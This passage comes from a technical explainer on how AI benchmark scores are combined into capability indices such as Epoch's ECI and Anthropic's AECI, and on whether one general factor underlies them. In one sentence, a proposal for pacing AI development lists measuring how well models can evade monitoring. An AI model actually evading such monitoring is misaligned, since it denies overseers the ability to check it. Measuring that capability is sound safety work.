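The results did not depend much on any particular group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated the yearly progress of the leading models each time. The median was 0.54 units on the paper's original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers report in their own publications than on benchmarks they don't report, as one would expect if developers tuned their models to the reported ones. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference may be due to chance.

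A stricter test is whether the index predicts something outside the data that went into it. The researchers used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of a task by how long people need for it. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85. Most single benchmarks did worse:

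| Predictor of METR's time horizon | R² |
|---|---|
| Combined capability score | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.75 |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |
| FrontierMath alone (about ten models) | 0.97 |

With only about ten models, FrontierMath's higher figure could easily be luck. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than using the average time horizon for every model. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and it suggests that a combined score can be the safer predictor even within one field. But the 0.85 is weaker support for the index than it looks, because newer models score higher on both measures.

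The score's prediction errors are related to which company developed the model, so a single number misses some differences that matter. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models identify the country in which a photo was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more heavily for code and Google DeepMind for images.

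### Current scores and laboratories' own versions

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI. In September, GPT-6 Astra had led with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That title refers to separate indices for the two fields. The September scores predate the Bayesian refit, so the eight-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is approximate.

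Small leads on the index mean little because the scores are uncertain. In Epoch AI's list of past leaders, the 90% interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3 and from 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini. A two-point lead, such as Astra's over Fable 5.1, is well within that uncertainty.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on this index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares that model's lead over Fable 5.2 to the step from Opus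 5 to Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's 179.4 and its 174 on Epoch's index come from different benchmarks, so the gap between them is meaningless. Comparisons between companies also need care, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one.

These figures became public in a debate about how to slow AI development down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but does not register the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Figures for four OpenAI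 models, which 机器之心 took from Kaplan's post, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, while their AECI rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, but would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results to look weaker on a broad index. He proposed tracking loss and a general index together, along with measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how well models can evade monitoring.

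### Does ten points mean the same everywhere on the scale?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 is, in theory, as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that this equality comes from the choice of curve and that the data could not have shown otherwise. IQ scores have the same problem, since the test's designers set the scale so that 85 and 115 are equally far from 100, but nobody has measured whether those gaps represent equal differences in intelligence.

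The objection is mathematically sound. Suppose we take the earlier benchmark, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and replace every capability and difficulty with e^((value − 140)/10). The models at 140, 150 and 160 move to 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the benchmark moves to 2.7. The predicted score is now C / (C + D), which again gives 27%, 50% and 73%. Every prediction stays the same, so no set of benchmark scores could fit one scale better than the other. But the two equal steps of ten points become steps of 1.7 and 4.7. If a developer released these three models a year apart, its progress would be steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second.

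This matters because people use the index to judge whether AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch agrees that absolute values and slopes are meaningless, but says that comparisons between models and relative changes in slope are still informative.

The reply is fully convincing for ranks, because no rescaling that preserves order can change them. Differences between models also have a concrete meaning if you convert them back into predicted scores on particular benchmarks, as Epoch's website does. The claim about slopes is harder to defend, because the rescaling above turned steady progress into acceleration. Ho and colleagues tried another curve, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. But this is a weak test, because the two curves are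 very similar in the middle.

Outside measures help more. Epoch found that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% from October 2024, and when the ECI was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The comparison still involves a choice of scale, because Epoch measures growth in the time horizon by how quickly it doubles, and the same progress counted in hours would look explosive throughout. Ho and colleagues' detection method is also prone to false positives, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

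### One dimension by assumption

Like most item response models, the ECI assumes a single ability and does not test for it. The program would return one number for each model even if coding and mathematics were completely unrelated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number "of course" cannot capture a model's capabilities, and write that they chose it to see whether the simplest method would give useful results.

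The prediction errors are better evidence. If abilities were unrelated, one number per model would predict scores within each benchmark poorly, and the averages of 0.71 and 0.81 count against this. But they can't show that one dimension is enough. Testing that requires fitting a version with more dimensions and checking whether it predicts hidden scores better, as Zhu did when comparing one factor with three. Ho and colleagues left this step to future work, and others have since built a version of the index with four axes.

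## What is left once the general factor is removed?

Some test scores can still correlate after a strong general factor is removed. Suppose, as before, that two coding tests and two maths tests correlate at 0.79 within each field and 0.68 across fields, so that general ability accounts for 68% of the variance in each test. Subtracting its contribution leaves 32% of the variance, and the two coding tests share 11 percentage points of that. The leftover coding scores therefore correlate at 0.11 / 0.32, or 0.34, while leftover coding and maths scores do not correlate. A model that scores higher on one coding test than its general ability predicts will tend to do so on the other too.

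Principal component analysis gives a different result on the same data. The first component explains 79% of the variance, including some of the variance shared only within the pairs. Once it is removed, the remaining coding and maths scores correlate at about −0.5. This correlation is negative because of the method. When the first component has only positive weights, every later component must mix positive and negative weights to stay uncorrelated with it. Later components therefore always look like trade-offs, and a model can score at one end of them without being bad at anything.

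### Factors in older language tests

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made one of the first attempts to map these patterns. They analysed 29 models, including GPT-3 and several of its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. To choose the number of factors they used the Hull method, which weighs a model's fit against its simplicity, and it pointed to three:

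| Factor | Typical tasks | Correlation with log model size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Summarising news, answering questions about a passage | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Core language modelling | Predicting the next word of ordinary text | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | School mathematics, abstract patterns | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Models with instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, were better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text. This makes sense because the training moves a model away from pure prediction. The correlation between instruction tuning and comprehension is too small to distinguish from zero in so few models.

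Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", but their data also contain a strong general dimension. The tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so a first principal component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning.

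The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same three factors, but it used the same 29 language models. Two of these, both large versions of InstructGPT, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while the next best scored 1.04 and most of the others scored below zero. Those two supply 78% of the squared variation in the reasoning scores, so in this sample the reasoning factor mostly separates them from the other 27.

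Eight factors emerged from a larger set of tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, a paper first titled *IQ Test for LLMs*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks. They had two language models propose a name for each factor from short descriptions of its main tasks. The factors cover:

- everyday language understanding
- entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another
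- reading long documents
- truthful instruction following
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgment
- precision with numbers and text
- graduate-level reasoning

The analysis assumes that the eight factors are uncorrelated, so anything general has to be spread across them.

Maimon and colleagues tested how stable this result was by refitting the factor model after removing 30% of the language models at random. None of the eight factors rotated by more than 14 degrees. Leaving out one task at a time rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. These are mild tests, because each new sample shares most of its data with the original. Comparing factors fitted to two separate samples of language models would be a harder test.

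The number of factors, eight, is less certain. It comes from the Kaiser criterion, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, combined with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Even a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would have about 18 eigenvalues above 1. Some of the factors are also weak. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so the factor accounts for only 14% of the variance in the task most closely related to it.

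The results also depend on the method. When Maimon and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the same table, models' standings on the components correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73 with their standings on the matching factors. They prefer their factors, partly because the average of the eight skill scores correlates at 0.73 with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, while the components' average correlates at 0.28. But a plain average of the task scores correlates at about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues attribute this higher figure to a few tasks that resemble what Arena users ask for. The Arena comparison covers 13 models, so its correlations are imprecise.

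Many of the HELM tasks appear in both studies, so we can check whether they group in the same way. Two news summarisation tasks and a set of conversational questions about a text stay together, loading on comprehension in the earlier study and on long documents in the later one. The tasks on the earlier study's reasoning factor do not stay together. That factor includes school mathematics and BBQ, a test of social bias. In the later study, BBQ moves to the entailment factor, and school mathematics divides between specialist knowledge and precision.

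### Does the general factor only measure size?

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a general factor could simply reflect model size. If so, removing the effect of size might reveal the underlying abilities. Kearns tested this idea on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short puzzles involving sarcasm, logic or keeping track of shuffled objects.

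Kearns calls the method a structured capabilities model. It adds one step to ordinary factor analysis:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = loadings × capabilities + error

Each capability has its own w, so some can grow faster with size than others. Kearns also corrects the scores for guessing and converts them to log-odds, which turns an S-shaped relationship into a straight line.

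An ordinary factor model of the raw scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. The structured model instead gave three main factors, covering simple counting and look-up (41%), sarcasm and common-sense reasoning about causes (36%), and tasks with many steps to keep in mind (14%). Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

In the thesis's other results, model size explains only part of the general dimension. A version with the log-odds conversion but without model size gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion was enough to split the factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask directly, most of the general dimension remained. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 (62% of the variance) to 9.3 (49%).

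Better prediction of unseen tests would be a stronger argument for the structured model. Kearns held out one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the weaker 80% of the scores on it, and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for principal components. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single subtask about sequences of events accounts for 70% of it. The held-out subtasks all came from the same benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence about prediction on new kinds of task.

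### "Claudiness"

Few of the models in these studies could act as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses newer models and many agentic tests. It uses the data behind the ECI, which then covered 39 benchmarks, but keeps only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used its best score on each benchmark.

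Epoch AI converted the scores to log-odds and filled each gap with an average over the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closer ones. The first principal component of the completed table explained about half of the variance, well below the 75% to 80% that other analyses of recent models found. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

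Parallel analysis gave a borderline result for the second component. Seven benchmarks hold about 80% of its squared weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
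| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The component seemed to mean "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at maths, until a colleague of the analyst recognised it as a description of Claude. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest are all from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, as one would expect if the component is independent of overall capability.

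The pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding and the finding by Ho and colleagues that the index's prediction errors depend on the developer. But the method of filling gaps may exaggerate the pattern. A Claude model's missing scores are filled in from the most similar models, which are likely to include other Claude models. That would make the family look more uniform than its actual test results are. Epoch AI describes general capability plus noise as "a pretty good approximation" of the data.

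### Four axes in place of one

A September 2026 version of the ECI replaces the single capability score with four in order to put people on the same scale as AI models. A single score could not fit both, because average people score 99.9% on VPCT but about 35% on MMLU, and many AI models show the opposite pattern.

They used multidimensional item response theory. Each model has four skills, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four loadings, a₁ to a₄, which are never negative:

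expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. Suppose a coding benchmark has loadings of 2 on agentic work and 0.5 on science, no loading on the other axes, d = 2 and c = 0. A model with an agentic skill of 1.5 and a science skill of 0 has a weighted sum of 3 and an expected score of 73%. A model with those skills reversed has a weighted sum of 0.75 and an expected score of 22%. The two models would swap scores on an otherwise identical science exam with the loadings reversed, and an index with one axis would rate them equal.

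The formula is compensatory, meaning strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but its estimates did not converge.

They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- **Fluid intelligence:** ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all visual puzzles.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** biology and chemistry questions from GPQA and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, together with FrontierMath.
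- **Agentic capabilities:** the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and a test called GBAEval, in which a model works through long tasks.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ.

A statistical model with four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one with a single axis. The researchers took the logarithm of the probability each model gave to each held-out score and summed these over the table. The total for four axes was higher by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. Three axes gave most of that gain, and the fourth added about 190. This is much stronger evidence for extra dimensions than a borderline second component is.

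Some of the gain may come from near-duplicates in the table. It lists each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry, and it includes GPQA Diamond alongside separate biology and chemistry sections of the same test. A hidden score is easy to predict when a near-copy of it stays in the table, and a fit with four axes can use such copies better than a fit with one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this problem by merging such variants first.

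The axes depend on assumptions, because only 6% of the table is filled in and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of skills and loadings therefore fit equally well. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program settled on two different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as non-specialists on every skill, and had the program favor solutions in which each new release in a model family improves on the last. All ten runs then found the same axes, but the runs still disagreed when only three axes were used.

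Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small AI models differently from the other six. Those four runs put people an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis. They also placed the best AI models lower than average people on fluid intelligence, while the other six placed them higher. The positions of the leading AI models barely changed, so comparisons among those models are more reliable than comparisons between models and people.

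The human scores in the data may also have helped create the axes. There are only about fifty of these scores, but they differ sharply from the usual AI pattern, most of all on the visual puzzles that define fluid intelligence. The researchers compared versions with one, three and four axes, but did not report a fit to the AI scores alone, which would show whether the puzzles still form their own axis.

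The legacy axis may describe only a group of old tests and the old models that took them, rather than a distinct ability. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for any model released after mid-2024.

### Which dimensions recur?

Even a careful analysis can find a dimension that disappears in other data. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, correlate at 0.50 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188, so a study of only the smaller group would find a clear trade-off between the two tests. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size.

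The size of the second component also depends on how finely the analyst divides a test. On a benchmark of function calling, where a model has to give correct instructions to other software, Sha and Zhao found that the second component explained 26% of the variance in average category scores but 5% in results for individual tasks. They warn that other analyses of category or benchmark averages, including Kearns's, may similarly overstate extra dimensions.

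Sha and Zhao also offer a quick measure of how many dimensions a set of tests has. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the components' shares of the variance, the effective dimensionality is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The measure equals 1 when one component accounts for all the variance and K when K components have equal shares. It is about 1.6 for the example with two coding and two maths tests. For the leaderboard's six benchmarks it is 1.7, and it ranges from 1.5 to 2.2 in different groups of models. Because the measure is an upper limit, these six benchmarks hold information on at most about two dimensions.

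Coding or agentic work is the best candidate for a dimension that recurs. Mathematics has no such fixed place:

| Analysis | Coding or agentic work | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Not tested | With reasoning and bias tests |
| Ruan and colleagues | Dominates the third component | With coding on the second component |
| Maimon and colleagues | No such factor | With faithful summarising |
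| Epoch AI | One end of the second component | Hardest problems at the opposite end |
| Four-axis index | An axis of its own | Hardest problems with scientific knowledge |

Coding or agentic work is distinct from other tasks in every analysis that tests it directly. The last two rows are not independent, however, because both use Epoch's collection of scores. In a rough clustering of 27 benchmarks from the same collection, software repair, command-line tasks and paid professional work also fell into one group, and graduate science and competition mathematics into another. Chess puzzles fell in with the work tasks, which nobody had predicted. Ruan and colleagues provide separate evidence, but it concerns writing short programs, which is a narrower skill than running a computer for hours. The near-zero correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro in Krakauer's data also suggests that coding is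 distinct, though it is based on few models.

Part of the disagreement about mathematics probably comes from the tests, since school word problems and research-level problems require different skills. A further analysis, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, gives mathematics its own factor. It covers more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks, and accounts for the base model each model was built from. It finds a chain of factors that runs from general problem-solving through instruction following to mathematics.

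Instruction following also appears in the eight-factor analysis, and reading documents appears both there and in the HELM study. Visual tests separate from the rest in both analyses of Epoch's data. Core language modelling, social and ethical judgment, and legacy question answering each appear only once. Language modelling may be missing elsewhere because few other studies score models on predicting ordinary text.

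The remaining dimensions are small compared with the general factor. The second component explains 7% of the variance in Krakauer's five benchmarks, and adding two more factors improved predictions only slightly in Zhu's data.

Small dimensions can still help someone decide which tests to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest of a model's scores. The search selected three tests of knowledge and science, one of competitive programming and one of visual puzzles, which together predicted the other scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

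## How much of the general factor comes from time, shared data and the choice of tests?

Benchmarks can correlate strongly even if no ability links them. If two unrelated skills both improve every year, models will rank in much the same order on each. A leaderboard full of nearly identical models also provides less evidence than the number of entries suggests. Other influences weaken the measured general factor, so its published shares of the variance, about 50% to 90%, could be too high or too low.

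### Release date and computing power

Suppose that coding and chess are unrelated skills, but developers steadily improve both. A model's score on each is the effect of its release date plus noise, and the noise in one skill has nothing to do with the noise in the other. If the noise has a variance of 1 and release dates contribute a variance of V, then

correlation = V / (V + 1)

In a sample that spans six years, V might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If we keep only the last eighteen months, the dates are spread a quarter as widely, so V falls to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.2. With twelve such skills, the first principal component would explain about 82% of the variance in the wide sample and 27% in the narrow one. The 82% is well within the range of published estimates, even though the example contains no common ability.

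Epoch AI warns that wide date ranges raise its own correlations in this way, especially when few models have scores on the benchmarks.

Narrowing the range of dates cannot show whether a common ability exists, because such an ability would also vary less among models of similar age. Subtracting the effect of date and seeing what correlation remains is more informative. In the example, the remaining correlation is zero. If models released on the same day also differed in a common ability with a variance of 1, the remaining correlation would be 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. Krakauer found positive correlations even after removing a linear time trend. The correction can also remove too much. If newer models are better because a single ability has improved, subtracting the effect of date subtracts part of that ability.

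Most of the general factor in Kearns's data also remained after controlling for model size. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor, so about half was not explained by the number of parameters. On individual tests, size accounted for 12% of the variation on a puzzle about who is lying and 52% on one about humorous misspellings.

Some of the rest may still come from differences in training compute. A standard approximation puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments a model learns from. Two models with 7 billion parameters, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, differ fifteenfold in compute, but a correction for parameter count does not adjust for that difference.

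In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Compute, together with whether a model dated from before or after November 2023, accounted for 94% of the variation on MMLU and 90% on GSM8K. This leaves little variation for a common ability independent of compute to explain. But the models differ a thousandfold in size, and a wide range of sizes raises these percentages just as a wide range of dates does.

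In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether later models score higher than earlier ones at the same amount of compute, using the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard's second version. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute, then measured what share of models from the next few months exceeded it. On four benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On competition mathematics and, to a lesser extent, instruction following, later models exceeded the estimated score more often.

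In these data, the shared upward trend comes mostly from compute, and the extra progress over time is specific to certain benchmarks. The comparison covers only the best open models at each level of compute, among those released up to March 2025.

Compute is a cause of ability, so a general factor that comes from compute can still reflect ability. Even if compute explained the whole factor, it could have done so by raising one ability or many at once.

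### Thousands of entries from a few base models

Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard were made from a small number of base models by further training (fine-tuning), merging or compression, so they are less independent of each other than a thousand schoolchildren taking a test.

Copying every model equally leaves the correlations unchanged but makes them look far more precise than they are. If we add 99 copies of each model to a table of 40, the table has 4,000 rows but no new information. Two unrelated benchmarks would typically show a chance correlation of about 0.16 with 40 independent models and 0.016 with 4,000. Kearns reports that even the weakest correlation among the subtasks, 0.11, is statistically significant because the sample is so large. It would take about 320 independent models to distinguish 0.11 from chance, and nobody knows how many independent models the 4,395 entries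 are equivalent to. Uneven copying is more harmful because a popular model family with an unusual profile of scores can then shape the factors.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to account for this dependence. They used the answers of 4,287 models from the same leaderboard, about 88 million answers in all. They began with a confirmatory factor analysis of individual questions, fitting six possible structures to repeated random samples of questions:

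| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

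AUC is the chance that a correct answer received a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hardy and colleagues preferred the fifth structure, a bifactor model, which both fits the data and predicts well.

The evidence for a general factor here comes from the correlations. A model with unrelated abilities predicted held-out answers just as well, but it fitted the correlations very badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.31. The index rose to 0.70 with one general factor and 0.80 with the bifactor model, still below the usual minimum of 0.90, though Hardy and colleagues argue that the usual cut-offs do not suit samples this large.

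Once the statistical model includes the general factor, most benchmarks measure little beyond it. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 means no measurement error. The specific factors for instruction following and mathematics had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29.

**Local dependence.** All these structures assume that, among models with the same abilities, a correct answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. Two questions could break this assumption if they are about the same passage, or if the correct answer to both is in position C and some models favour C. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that stayed correlated under all six structures, which also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related.

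Local dependence, meaning correlation between questions that the model's factors don't explain, could make the general factor look stronger than it is. In data from people, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb local dependence into it. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody has studied whether it also happens with language models. They also shuffled questions between benchmarks at random and found that flexible statistical models could still fit well, so good fit alone is weak evidence that a structure is right.

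**Who made the model.** Hardy and colleagues then used generalizability theory, a method that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation, but they don't affect how models rank. The contributor, meaning whoever made the model, accounted for about 9%, the architecture (the design of the network) for 4%, and the deployment type, such as base model or chat model, for 2%. Combinations of these sources and unexplained variation made up the rest. With benchmark difficulty excluded, the contributor's share would be about 15%.

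The "contributor" label groups entries by where they came from and how well their makers documented them, so it also reflects unrecorded differences in training data and methods. The 9% reflects how far a contributor's models are above or below average on all the benchmarks together, so it contributes directly to a general factor. Contributors' particular strengths on single benchmarks accounted for another 4%. Deployment type accounted for more of the differences on particular benchmarks (5%) than in overall level (2%). For example, models set up with a chat template scored much higher on the specific factor for instruction following and lower on the one for the MuSR reasoning test.

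**The effect of size.** The general factor also has a steadier relationship with model size than raw scores do. Hardy and colleagues measured this as

reliability of the slope = β² / (β² + variance of the slope)

where β is the average gain for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the variance describes how much that gain differs between settings. The result was 0.53 for raw scores, so the differences between settings were almost as large as the average effect. For the general factor it was 0.97.

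The contrast comes partly from the method, because differences between benchmarks caused 30% of the instability in the raw slope, and a single factor common to all benchmarks cannot have such differences. Hardy and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. Still, after they controlled for contributor and deployment type, model size had a large effect on the general factor and about half as large an effect on the specific factor for knowledge. It had almost no effect on the specific factors for GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, so larger models did better on those two tests because they did better in general.

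The correction changed the top of the ranking most. Models' rankings on the general factor and on the leaderboard correlated at 0.86, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

### Training for the tests

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce answers from memory. Developers can also raise scores legitimately by training on similar questions or on the same answer format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task".

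They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained far more, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

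Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained only the older models on these materials and recreated the gaps, with 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. In the second, they changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no advantage in the usual format, which checks which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. When the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at the multiple-choice format itself.

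Preparing models for tests could strengthen or weaken the general factor. Practice with multiple-choice questions raises scores on every multiple-choice test, so those tests will correlate more strongly if some developers provide this practice and others do not. Practice for one particular test weakens its correlation with other tests, because it raises a model's rank on that test alone.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the net effect. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks, trained each model on each benchmark's own practice questions, and compared the results with the scores from before:

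| Measure | Before extra training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement of Natural Questions with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.52 means that the benchmarks agree on 76% of model pairs, and 0.76 means they agree on 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

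In this sample, unequal preparation had made part of the general factor harder to see. Another result counts against the possibility that the extra training itself made the models alike. Before that training, the researchers measured how well each base model predicted web pages and scientific papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. The resulting ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after the extra training at 0.78. For models that had already had instruction tuning, the agreement was only 0.51.

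The rise to 86% is weaker evidence for a single ability than it appears. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rises with training compute, so equal training may mainly have exposed differences in scale. Most of the benchmarks are older multiple-choice tests, which provide little evidence about performance on tasks such as repairing software. Equal training also removes specialisation that users would notice, so the 70% figure better describes models as their developers released them.

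Many newer benchmarks have no practice questions to train on. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a substitute for this training that needs only one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the test questions. This method made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar.

Developers have reasons to keep preparing their models unequally for benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats a leaderboard as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. If testers gave every model the same training first, the game would have exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium would rank the models by their underlying quality.

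Direct contamination is harder to measure because most developers do not publish their training data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, but this does not rule it out on other benchmarks.

### The choice of tests and models

A factor describes differences within a particular group of models on a particular set of tests. If all or none of the models have an ability, it creates no differences between them, so an analysis of correlations cannot find it. For example, all current chatbots can write grammatical English, so grammar will not appear as a factor among them, however much they depend on it.

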